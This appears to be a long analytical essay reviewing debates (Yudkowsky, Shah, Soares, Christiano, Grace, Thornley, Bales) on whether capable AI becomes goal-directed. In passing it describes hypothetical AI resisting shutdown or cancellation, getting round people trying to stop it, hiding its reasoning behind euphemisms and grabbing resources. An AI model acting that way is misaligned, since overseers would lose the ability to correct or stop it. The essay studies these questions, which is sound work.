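In 2026 Yudkowsky replied under Shah's post that the objection had entirely missed the original argument. His example is again a circle of preferences, among apples, bananas and cherries, which lets a trader collect a penny at each exchange. In practice, AI developers train systems by reinforcement learning, and almost any training environment that grades later outcomes will penalise circular behaviour. Natural selection penalised it in animals too, so in daily life they mostly act as if they had ranked desires. A system *could* in principle have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would remove it.

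This argument is stronger than the one Shah criticised because it begins with how people make AI systems. Someone, apparently the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replied that it is a perfectly good argument for a premise, and that Shah had only asked for the premise. As in the 2021 exchange, the full argument still needs to start with a reason why outcomes matter to the system. Without such a reason, instrumental convergence doesn't follow, since a system might want only to act at random and never plan ahead, and could be extremely good at that. "Developers will train it on outcomes" is one such reason, and people can dispute it as a forecast about developers and training methods.

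Some of the argument that followed was about the meaning of "coherence arguments." One participant took the phrase to cover the whole family, including Yudkowsky's claim about training. The opposing view was that it had always referred to the mathematical part, and that a prediction about how companies will train their systems is a different sort of claim. To show how much depends on the premise about outcomes, the same side imagined high-school students running a pretend stock market. The students don't care about their play money and want only to make the prices show funny numbers, such as 69 or 666, so nobody takes the obvious chances for profit that appear everywhere. The reply was that these students would soon run out of money, and that players who traded coherently would then dominate the market.

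That reply is correct about markets, which remove incoherent traders by taking their money. The premise needs a comparable mechanism in training, but training removes a preference only if it lowers the system's score. Running in circles wastes time and would usually lower the score. Stopping when told to stop may not lower it, if none of the training tasks reward the system for carrying on. So even if training reliably eliminates the silly preferences over histories in Yudkowsky's example, it could leave in place the ones that matter most for safety.

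Byrnes elsewhere gives three arguments, from external competition, internal competition and training, for expecting the kind of ruthless AI to which instrumental convergence fully applies. He considers them all "directionally valid". Similarly, the answer to Yudkowsky states a very strong default expectation that powerful future systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes, but its author knows of no proof that they must. The author thinks this lack of proof is important for alignment research because it leaves some hope of building a capable system that also cares about how it gets its results.

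## Testing whether ability alone brings goals with it

Yudkowsky's critics asked why outcomes should matter to an AI system. The boldest answer is that any system that can do difficult things in the real world already has goals, so nobody has to give a separate reason. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah rejected the version of this answer that relies on theorems. A better version relies on what difficult tasks are like.

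### Soares on long tasks

The AI researcher Nate Soares responded to a common objection in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Large language models had become impressive without seeming to want anything, and people were asking when those who had predicted agents would change their minds. Soares pointed out that the models were also poor at long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project or a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing. He thinks these two observations are more or less the same fact. If so, the lack of wants is not reassuring, because models will come to want things as they become able to do long tasks.

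A long task takes place in a world that is too big to see all at once and keeps producing surprises. A system that chased something new at each surprise would miss its original target. To reach the target from many starting points and past many obstacles, a system must keep working out what has gone wrong, finding a way round it and turning back towards the target. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, which concerns what a system does, however it works inside. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but it would start to be useful to talk about its goals if it threw out its oranges, crawled off to find apples and plugged itself in.

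A chess program already has some of this property, because it steers the board towards checkmate from many positions and wins however its opponent moves. Soares therefore treats wanting as a matter of degree and expects it to grow with ability at long tasks. He also points to humans, who eat well partly because they find new ways to feed themselves after hunting their usual prey to extinction.

All this supports agency in the task sense, as it almost has to, because the term means steering towards a target around obstacles. Soares himself finds the connection nearly tautological. Unlike Shah's made-up utility functions, the claim does have content, because the twitching robot wants nothing in Soares's sense. But if we already know that a system reliably reaches its target, we learn nothing more from being told that it "wants" the target. To predict danger, we would need to know that the steering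 continues outside the task or aims at something other than the task.

Soares makes a second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument. A system that has to pursue some target to do well at X need not be pursuing X itself. Early humans, for example, wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, which used to go together with passing on genes. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they were trying to pass on their genes as widely as possible, but the invention of birth control showed that they weren't. Soares thinks an AI's real targets will very probably be a similar mix. In his view, by the time anyone notices, the system will be excellent at getting round obstacles, including people trying to shut it down.

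This second claim is about the own-goal sense, and the argument from long tasks doesn't establish it. That argument shows only that a system has to steer towards something during a task, not that its target stays the same from one task to the next. The birth-control example assumes that targets last, because people do have lasting wants. Whether an AI has them too depends on how people train it.

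A later review of the post, apparently by Byrnes, finds its main insight correct but not new. A safety researcher is glad that language models don't doggedly pursue long-term goals by themselves, while an investor who hopes for an AI that can run a company as well as Jeff Bezos complains about the same thing. Solving the investor's problem would remove the researcher's reason for comfort. But the reviewer denies that this proves disaster will follow. A system might want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, as people can, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. Its designers might manage to shape its desires so that betrayal never looks attractive, or people might keep humans in the loop and not build such systems.

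### The chess oracle

People could also avoid building a system that steers by getting the whole plan in advance from what this literature calls an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They could ask it how to cure cancer, then carry out the plan themselves.

In an earlier comment, Soares argued that for many hard tasks no such answer exists. To write down a biologist's entire research programme beforehand, the oracle would have to cover every possible result of the first experiment, every possible result of the next, and so on. The branches would soon become too numerous for any memory to hold. Planning would also take too long, because a surprising result often makes a scientist rethink the concepts behind the experiment, and the oracle would have to do this rethinking for every possible result, including those that never occur. Writing "run the experiment, then think about what you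 find" takes far less memory and time, but that instruction works only if someone or something, which Soares calls a reasoner, is there to do the thinking.

The same thing happens in chess, even though the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. Suppose the opponent has only three sensible replies at each turn and the game lasts 40 moves. A complete set of instructions would need 3^40 branches, or about 10^19, which is too many for any oracle to list at the start of the game. A chess program avoids this problem by waiting for each reply and then examining only positions that can still arise.

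Soares concludes that an oracle has few options when the task is hard enough. It may find no plan, or run out of memory or time, and then it is useless. It may propose a plan that involves running a reasoner as events unfold, and then people have to make that reasoner safe. Or it may request new information after every step and return one small action at a time, which people can't evaluate in isolation. In that case the oracle is steering events, and calling it an "oracle" gives people a false sense of safety.

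Readers tested the chess example. Perhaps a beginner could beat the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen with a book of lines in which his replies are nearly forced. But even if each reply in a 40-move line is 98 per cent predictable, the whole line has only a 45 per cent chance of occurring. One reader followed a real opening through a database of games, and after six moves the chance that Black had made all the expected replies had fallen to 20 per cent. Soares accepted that a plan could be compressed to some extent without a full reasoner, and had already allowed that a cure for cancer might come from an enormous amount of fast trial and error. A commenter on the 2023 post accepted that the argument applies to planning, where unexpected events keep interfering, but was less sure that it applies to design work.

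The chess oracle example shows that many hard tasks require something to keep choosing while the task is under way, but it doesn't follow that whatever does the choosing cares how the task ends. People can ask the oracle a separate question at every step ("What would be a good action now?"), and the oracle may do no more than answer each question well. One critic of Soares imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews the AI's work an hour at a time and rates how promising it looks. An AI trained this way would be more likely to aim at actions the reviewer approves of than at the result in six months. The critic conceded that this method might perform much worse, but thought this was unclear.

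### Christiano's objection

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with Soares that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, but thinks Soares overstates how closely this is tied to long tasks. He began his objection with a test.

Suppose a system is good at identifying which action would lead to the most X, and we then ask it which action would lead to the most Y. If it had X as a goal all along, it should still steer towards X. If it answers the new question just as well, it may only be good at working out the results of actions, with the target supplied by the question. A chess program behaves in this second way. When it is switched to the other side, it searches just as thoroughly for moves that beat the side it was helping before.

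If such a system is connected to tools that carry out its suggestions and is told whenever something goes wrong, it achieves X despite obstacles, so by Soares's definition it wants X. Christiano was willing to accept the definition, but he noted that the language models of 2023 already met it. When people asked them how to achieve something, they suggested ways around the difficulties, and when connected in this way they often succeeded. That makes it hard to see why Soares wrote that AI showed little sign of wanting. The people he was answering already knew that a model would pursue an outcome on request. By denying that AI wants things, they meant that it had no stable preferences of its own, for instance about its training.

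Wanting on request is not enough for the risk argument. If users can change what a system wants by typing a different request, and can test the system beforehand, its wants are not much of a threat. Arguments about catastrophe depend on people being unable to do these things. Christiano suspected that the following argument gets most of its force from a change in the meaning of "want":

1. A system that completes long tasks wants something.
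2. A system that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures.
3. So a system that completes long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures.

Premise 1 is true by definition if "wanting" means agency in the task sense. Premise 2 is plausible for agents in the own-goal sense. The conclusion follows only if both premises use the same sense, and whichever sense that is, one of them needs much more support.

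Christiano's objection applies only if the system accepts new requests, since otherwise they don't change its target. When a driver types in a new destination, the route planner drops the old one. Engineers might build an agent that does the same three months into a project, or they might end up with one that treats a cancellation message as an obstacle to finishing. Both agents are good at long tasks, so we can't infer from that ability which kind we have. The agent that won't accept cancellation could be dangerous even though a user chose its goal, as in Russell's example of the cancer cure.

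Another commenter said that a person can think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that this person still wants something, such as to answer the question, and probably has further goals that answering serves. By analogy, the defender argued, an AI that is good enough at hard and varied questions would probably have goals too, and answering questions is unlikely to be the main one. But the analogy starts from humans, who have goals whether or not anyone asks them anything. Another reply was that a system can explain how to solve a problem without trying to overcome obstacles to giving the explanation. Such a system would not try to stop someone from pulling the plug halfway through.

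Christiano also asked for an example of a task that no AI could do until it wanted things. He thought foreshadowing was a poor example because a writer can decide what will happen, note it down and then add the hints. AI systems were already getting better at long tasks, so he thought people who had expected agents should change their minds somewhat. A supporter of Soares suggested a test in which developers remove all discussion of some deep idea from a model's training data and see whether the model discovers it. A model that passed would be original, but it isn't obvious why it would have to want anything.

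Another critic gave a 70 per cent chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. The critic was 85 per cent confident that, if this happened, systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, could do it. A defender of Soares objected that nobody knows how to measure "tool-like", and compared the line between tools and agents to the puzzling line between living and non-living matter. The critic would have accepted ratings from a sample of AI researchers of how much a system seemed to want things. Testing whether wanting grows with ability requires some measure of this kind, as well as a measure of ability.

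### Whether a controllable want is still a want

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster whose views are close to Soares's, answered Christiano by separating whether a system wants something from whether people can see and control what it wants. He thought it confusing to build a lack of control into the definition of wanting. He was happy to say that a language model wants things when it has a suitable prompt and runs inside software that keeps calling it. He placed such a system between the bare model and a human on a spectrum of wanting. He agreed that an agent that wanted exactly what its prompt specified would be very safe, but he thought it would still count as wanting something.

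Kokotajlo mainly worried that this control might not last. The language-model agents of 2023 did much of their reasoning in plain English that people could read. He was studying what happens when the written reasoning no longer reveals what a system is thinking, for example because the system has learned to use euphemisms when it considers whether its goals conflict with its makers'. His opponents accepted that a great deal of reinforcement learning could remove the transparency they relied on.

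After that, the two sides were close to agreement. One critic said it would be clearer to show people language-model agents achieving goals and warn that such agents will become more common and more competent, which would make them more frightening if they ever wanted something that conflicts with what people want. Kokotajlo replied that he already used almost exactly that pitch. I think he is right that wanting and controllability are separate questions.

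But his answer weakens the claim that ability alone is enough.

If controllability is a separate question, a system's ability to do long tasks implies only that it is an agent in the task sense, and someone still has to argue that people will lose control.

### The model and the software around it

A language model by itself turns text into more text. The software around it, often called a scaffold, might prompt the model for a plan, prompt it to criticise the plan, carry out a step, prompt it for a summary of what happened and begin again. The combined system of model, scaffold and tools may pursue an outcome very persistently, even though the model's own inputs and outputs may show no sign of a lasting goal.

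Some of Soares's critics found this reassuring, because the persistence in such a system comes from the part that people wrote and understand. One compared the model to an employee who thinks only about the current task, and the part people wrote to a manager who cares about the long term and keeps assigning new tasks. The comparison would fail if the model had hidden goals, or if most of the agent's power came from reinforcement learning.

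The commenter who suggested the two boxes also tried to argue Soares's side. Systems that are better at removing obstacles are more useful, so people have a reason to build them. As problems get more complicated, it becomes inefficient for a person to deal with each obstacle, so people let the system handle more of them. After enough rounds of this, the whole system could be dangerous even if nobody had trained a network with goals about the outside world. The commenter doubted this would happen and thought language models gave builders many chances to choose a safer design.

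This possibility means that nobody can refute the agency premise by examining the model alone. Suppose a scaffold keeps a file with the words "increase the company's revenue" and shows it to the model every morning. The model may have no preferences, but the combined system carries the same goal through every task, which brings it close to agency in the own-goal sense. Anyone with access can still edit the file, but the system becomes much harder to correct if the model, when asked how to increase revenue, suggests locking it.

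### Which tasks need an agent

Johnswentworth has argued that the danger lies in the plans themselves, whatever produces them. Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* reconstructs the argument as a dialogue. It considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before any agent has chosen one. On this argument, most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them. A careful researcher could inspect the plans and reject the harmful ones, but might not recognise them all, and might have to read many before finding a good one.

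Ngo replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without acquiring any resources. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but was willing to suppose that it works for taking over the galaxy. The argument therefore doesn't identify what makes a task dangerous, so we can't use it to judge whether curing cancer is more like beating a grandmaster or taking over the galaxy.

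One suggestion was that danger depends on how difficult a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, while starting a large company also involves many other people. Ngo found this sensible but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another reader defended the argument even for chess. An oracle looking for the plan most likely to win might advise a player to ask his opponent, a grandmaster, about a trip to Madrid. The grandmaster would realise that the player knew about his affair there and would lose on purpose.

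Ngo agreed that a highly agentic system might do better by such methods. But it would probably misbehave on almost any task, so we can learn little from its behaviour about the first AI that can do a particular task well. Selecting programs for excellent chess need not produce a blackmailer, because playing that well doesn't require blackmail. Ngo also suspects that humans are a misleading guide. Evolution shaped them strongly for agency, and they had spread across the world long before they could do advanced mathematics. An AI might have the opposite profile, with much more talent for science than for taking over. He expects this reasoning to stop helping once systems are so general that they could easily take over even though it isn't their main strength.

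*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, which responds to a recent book by Yudkowsky and Soares, also gives a more hopeful view of systems of intermediate ability, which could help with safety research. Its main reason is that people don't need to give AI systems long-term goals that would remain acceptable under extreme optimisation.

The argument about lists of plans shows at most that an oracle with no goals of its own could give people a plan that is dangerous to carry out. It does not establish that the oracle is an agent in the own-goal sense. It is also an argument from proportions, like the one about aeroplane windows, so it depends on how the oracle selects plans from the list.

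### Google Maps and general models of the world

A similar disagreement arose under Shah's post. The reviewer who thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, apparently the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, argued that protecting the world from unsafe AI will require very sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to produce them is goal-directed almost by definition. Shah replied that planning doesn't imply goal-directedness. His example was Google Maps, which finds plans that lead to outcomes people want when people carry them out, but doesn't try to gain resources or avoid shutdown.

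Kosoy considered Google Maps an irrelevant example because it works only within a model that people gave it. A generally intelligent system starts with few assumptions and builds its own sophisticated model of the world. According to Kosoy, any sufficiently sophisticated model implies that things like resources are useful, so instrumental convergence follows. Kosoy suspected that even an AI for pure mathematics would have to build its own models to surpass humans.

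Kosoy also thought it made little difference whether a human or the AI carries out the plan. People who follow a plan they don't understand are effectively an extension of the AI, and people who do understand it could just as well let the AI carry it out.

Instrumental convergence doesn't follow from a general model alone. A system can know that money is useful for most purposes without having a purpose. Thorstad describes a similar gap between what would serve an agent's goals and what the agent will pursue, but here the system may not have any goals to serve. Kosoy's argument works for a general system that already has a goal in the own-goal sense, but a general model doesn't provide that goal.

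However, general knowledge makes a planner in the task sense more dangerous. A general planner with the same job as Google Maps could recommend bribing a traffic officer, which Google Maps can't do because its map contains no officers or bribes. Kosoy is right that a human who follows instructions blindly offers no protection against this, but a human who understands the plan can refuse. Letting the AI act directly would remove that chance.

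### Beliefs, desires and AlphaZero

Jebari and Lundborg base *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* on the difference between knowing and wanting. They use a standard philosophical account of action, which compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes it easier to reach a destination but doesn't supply one. They define desiring something as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Desire in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness, and they are willing to ascribe desires even to a thermostat.

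Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it leads the rabbit to want a particular salad when it finds one. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, only desires to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. Jebari and Lundborg therefore call AlphaZero superintelligent at chess but not a general agent, while cats are general agents but not superintelligent.

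Their argument has four steps:

1. The world can confirm or correct a belief directly, but not a desire. Looking out of the window can tell people whether it is raining, but not whether to want rain.
2. A new desire must therefore come from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
3. A desire that comes from an existing one can't be more productive than its source. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can produce a desire to advance a pawn, but a desire to advance a pawn can't produce a desire to win.
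4. So a specialised agent can't turn itself into a general agent merely by becoming more intelligent.

Jebari and Lundborg direct this against a scenario they attribute to Bostrom, in which a specialised system acquires general agency as it improves itself. They don't rule out that engineers could build a general agent by accident and mistake it for a specialised one. In their example, Iron Ore AI has the broad desire to make pig iron from iron ore but knows very little. As it gets smarter, it learns that a lot of ore lies under human settlements. They consider such an accident unlikely but don't argue the point in full.

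Jebari and Lundborg also warn against seeing broad desires in machines that have narrow ones. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a computer earns points when its character saves sheep, and learns to avoid a wolf that can kill the character. Tegmark interprets this as a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg reply that the computer has only learned which sequence of moves gives the highest score, and would not avoid other predators. Someone else suggested to them that a robot lawnmower might learn that sticks obstruct it and then want to remove the tree they fall from. They answer that household robots follow much narrower rules, such as changing direction after a bump.

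Ngo agrees that agency and intelligence are different, but disputes the paper's terms and its argument. Ngo argues that if a thermostat has desires, a rock could desire to behave like a rock, and would then be superintelligent at it. Such a desire is again agency in the trivial sense. Ngo also notes that the published paper misquotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The misquotation refers to the agent's own goals instead. A program that can only play chess is not superintelligent by the original definition.

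Ngo's main objection is that a system can acquire a desire in two ways. It can work out that something new would help it get what it already wants, or something can modify it, as training does. A network with random weights has no desires, but after enough adjustments it may want to win at StarCraft, and a complex enough training environment might turn it into a general agent.

Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the training algorithm is an outside influence, which their argument permits. Ngo replies that the boundary of the agent is arbitrary. We can describe the network and the algorithm that adjusts it as separate, or as two parts of one system. If they are one system, general agency emerges from within it. He adds that Bostrom's example was an evolutionary search process, which is not itself a general agent but can give rise to one.

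A commenter on Ngo's reply suggested that a language model such as GPT-3 may learn something about how to be an agent by learning to predict text written by people, who are agents. The commenter also found the exception for Iron Ore AI circular, because the paper offers no way to tell in advance which systems have broad desires.

A system with narrow desires can still have broad effects. A commenter on Shah's post described how a chess program could come to shut down other programs on the same computer. Its search uses so much memory that the operating system closes other programs to free some. The chess program can then search further and play better, so training could reinforce the search pattern that led to this. The program would have taken resources without knowing that other programs exist. AlphaZero itself might not be able to learn this, but the commenter thought some related designs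 could. This is a side effect of agency in the task sense, and the program still has no desire about anything beyond chess.

Jebari and Lundborg's strongest point is that better reasoning about chess doesn't by itself give a program reasons to care about anything else. This counts against inferring from ability alone that a system has agency in the sense of having goals of its own. Ngo's reply doesn't support that inference, because it relies on training to supply the goals.

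## Whether training and the pressure to be consistent produce goals

Ngo replies to Jebari and Lundborg that goals come from training, which can turn a network with random weights into a system with the goal of winning. Other defenders of the agency premise cite a more general source of goals, the losses a system incurs when its preferences conflict. They expect these losses to push capable systems towards consistency, and consistent systems to pursue goals. Either process could produce an agent even if nobody set out to build one.

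### The money pump

An agent has an apple. It prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and it will pay a cent to exchange any fruit for one it prefers. A trader offers it three exchanges:

| Exchange | The agent gives | The agent gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple and 1 cent | cherry | 1 cent |
| 2 | cherry and 1 cent | banana | 2 cents |
| 3 | banana and 1 cent | apple | 3 cents |

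The agent ends up three cents poorer with the same fruit. It wanted each exchange when the trader offered it, and it will accept the first one again, so after 100 rounds the trader has gained three dollars. No utility function over fruit fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple.

As with Ngo's traveller, this is a loss only if the agent cares about what it ends up with and not about how it got there.

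Even an agent that loses money this way may never change. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page by Grace, gives four conditions for the agent to change. It has to detect the circle, which is hard if the circle runs through thousands of preferences. The likely loss has to be big enough to deserve attention. The agent has to treat the loss as a reason to change, and not conclude that losing three cents must be good because each exchange was good. It also has to be able to alter its own preferences. One reader of Grace's work added that it might be enough for the agent to refuse to deal with this particular trader and leave its preferences as they are.

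### Grace's argument that consistency is a force

Shah had shown that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so requiring coherence rules out no behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agreed, but replied that forecasts depend on probabilities, and the requirement can still make some behaviour more likely. Grace described three ways this could happen: an agent may reform its own conflicting preferences, its makers may favour designs without such conflicts, or consistent agents may outcompete inconsistent ones. Grace mainly developed the first.

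That argument depends on a difference between being consistent and looking consistent. Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once the couple agrees on where to go. Similarly, two robots may twitch on the floor in the same way, one because it has no preferences and the other because its preferences conflict. A utility function can describe both robots' behavior, but only the second robot has a reason to change.

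Grace's more realistic example is an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym. It accepts a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, $1 more than at first, and can't attend the morning classes. If the program's goals are for its user to have both a good membership and more money, it has failed by its own standards and could do better by weighing the two consistently.

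It doesn't follow immediately that a reformed system pursues goals more strongly, but Grace expects it to, because reform usually changes a system as little as possible. Suppose a creature will trade a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue balls, depending on the moment. It is more likely to settle on a price of 12 than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades or something unrelated. It then wants roughly what it wanted before, but wastes less. Similarly, two people with different destinations who keep swapping the driver's seat get less far in any direction than either would alone.

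Grace was cautious about the strength of this force, since hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. For example, many people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles.

### Ngo's and Shah's replies

Ngo objects that nobody has explained what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximiser. Grace appeals to preferences inside the system, but suggests that a preference is a tendency to favour some outcomes across many circumstances. Such a tendency is again a fact about behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies.

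Ngo compares expected utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, such as that more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it isn't clear what it would mean for them to have more health points. Kokotajlo replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even if nobody had fully defined "damage". Ngo accepted that, but said that a doctor designing an artificial liver needs to know about cells and metabolism, and that "as many health points as possible" is useless as a specification. Ngo thinks that reasoning about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities has the same problem.

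Shah replied that Grace had answered a claim he didn't make. He had denied that intelligence alone implies goals, whereas Grace's argument starts with a system that already has some. Grace then distinguished *weakly* having goals, which means having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from *strongly* having them, which means pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that the argument makes sense as an account of how weak goals become strong ones. Both thought that the pressure to be consistent probably vanishes for systems with no goals at all, and neither knew how strong it is for other systems. The argument doesn't cover the step from intelligence to weak goals, which Shah considered one of the weaker steps in the case for AI risk. He found it plausible, for example, that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything.

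Shah also came to think that coherence matters less than a particular way of choosing plans. A system that considers many plans, predicts their results, scores them by some simple measure and carries out the highest-scoring one will give high scores to plans that disempower people, if those plans raise the measure. A system that predicts the results of plans and explains them to people could be just as consistent and very useful without choosing plans this way. Another participant suggested that an oracle working to make its beliefs more consistent might start using any extra memory within reach. Shah doubted this because he expected that a language model trained to reason step by step, then connected to an external memory, would not use the memory in any particularly useful way unless trained to.

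Grace's force also acts only on preferences that can conflict. A route planner may take one driver to the airport in the morning and another away from it in the afternoon. If we treat the planner as a single agent, it spends fuel to undo its own work, like the agent with the fruit. But it has no preference about where cars are in general, so it loses nothing by its own standards and has no reason to merge the two tasks into one aim. Its owner might still have a reason to change it. In Grace's example, an owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, while the owner's AI pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday. The AI may be consistent if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, but together they waste money. This kind of pressure makes an AI consistent with its owner's aims without giving it aims of its own.

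### Thornley on incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote the 2023 review that found no theorem stating that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The results that people cite fall short in different ways:

| Result | What it connects | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | axioms about preferences, with expected utility | any reference to dominated strategies |
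| Dutch book arguments | faulty degrees of belief, with bets that lose for certain | any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | axioms about degrees of belief, with probabilities | any reference to preferences |
| Complete class theorem | undominated policies, with expected utility | a reason to expect complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

The most important gap concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can violate completeness even though it has to choose something, because there are two ways to have no preference. One is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. The other is what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still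 be unable to rank them when the egg comes with a dollar. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, and no utility function represents them.

A money pump can exploit gaps too. Suppose the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may trade them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so it may then trade the album for the egg. It has now lost a dollar for nothing. In the fruit example the agent preferred to make every exchange, but here its preferences only permit each one. So it can protect itself by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album.

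Thornley shows that this rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences. Suppose the agent can take A now or go on to choose between B and C. It foresees that choice and wouldn't go on if both were worse than A, so at least one of them, say C, is not worse than A. The rule could force the agent to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A while the agent preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, which is a contradiction. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. If it lacks that knowledge, we can attribute a loss to ignorance rather than to its preferences.

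Shah replied that coherence theorems do exist, and stated one. Let *P*(*v*, *w*) be the amount an agent in situation *v* would pay to move to situation *w*, and suppose that no round trip has a positive total price. Then:

if *P*(*u*, *v*) > 0 and *P*(*v*, *w*) > 0, then *P*(*w*, *u*) < 0

Otherwise a trader could take the agent from *u* to *v* to *w* and back to *u* at a profit. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only such circles, which is much less than establishing expected utility maximisation. It also assumes completeness, as Shah had said himself, because *P* gives a price for every pair of situations. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left out an assumption, as people often do when they put a theorem into English. Shah saw the worry about completeness as a version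 of his own point that no theorem can show that a system must have preferences.

Thornley's objection succeeds against the claim about theorems, but it gives only limited reassurance about risk. An agent might have a preferential gap between paperclips and staples and still prefer more of both to less of both. It would then benefit from a factory that makes both, and from stopping anyone who wanted to close the factory. Such an agent doesn't maximise expected utility, but it still has the kind of goals the risk argument requires.

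### Bales on the costs of consistency

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, asks whether AI systems would benefit much from being impossible to exploit. Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, but doesn't defend this in detail. Bales puts more stress on the failure of the argument for the axiom of continuity. Suppose an agent will not accept any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. It will pay a penny to remove the risk, whether that risk is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. This may be strange, but it doesn't guarantee a loss, so a trader can't use it as a money pump.

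Bales also doubts that developers or market forces will remove every opportunity for exploitation. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, but the board's majority preferences are circular. Companies with boards like this have survived intense competition, so either circular preferences seldom do much harm or majority voting has benefits that make up for it.

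One reason an agent may lose little by having inconsistent preferences is that a money pump requires someone who knows those preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to offer. People who take advantage of others normally use false information, threats or a better understanding of the stock market, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. Effort spent making an AI fully consistent might do more good if spent teaching it about finance.

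Making its preferences consistent can even look bad to the agent itself. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor without this cycle. If it gives the successor a preference for A over C, the successor will spend money to replace C with A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying to make things worse.

Bales's case has weak points, several of which the paper acknowledges. AI systems may be easier to exploit than people if a rival can read their code. An agent can also lose without any trader. For example, a delivery robot that keeps driving back and forth between two depots wastes fuel even if nobody profits. Bales replies that such losses justify only limited consistency, in situations the agent often meets. Bales still concludes that development will push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, especially in common situations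 and where exploitation is a serious risk, but not necessarily bring them close to it. Coherence arguments support little more than this conclusion, which applies whether the system's preferences are about paperclips or about following instructions.

### Learning from text and learning from results

To find out what a system will be consistent about, we have to look at how people train it. Most of the training of a language model consists of predicting text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that actually came next:

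imitation: maximise Σ log P(next word | words so far)

This sum doesn't depend on what the next word leads to. If the text records a chess game, the model gets as much credit for predicting a blunder as for predicting a brilliant move.

Outcome-based training works differently. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code, a checker scores the results, and training raises the probability of attempts that scored well:

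outcome-based training: maximise Σ P(attempt) × score(attempt)

This describes how training selects between versions of the model. It looks just like the formula for expected utility, with the score as the utility, but a version can do well by this measure without having the score, or anything else, as its own goal.

Steven Byrnes, whose arguments about ruthless AI came up in the dispute over Shah's essay, thinks the two methods have very different effects on safety. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that present language models get nearly all their ability from imitation. He illustrates this with invented figures for the chance that a model writes a correct proof: 10^−50 before training, 0.1 per cent after learning to predict text, 1 per cent after training on human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after training on problems with checkable answers. On these figures, imitation multiplies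 the chance by 10^47 and all later training by only 300. On this view, later training mostly selects among behaviours the model learned from human text.

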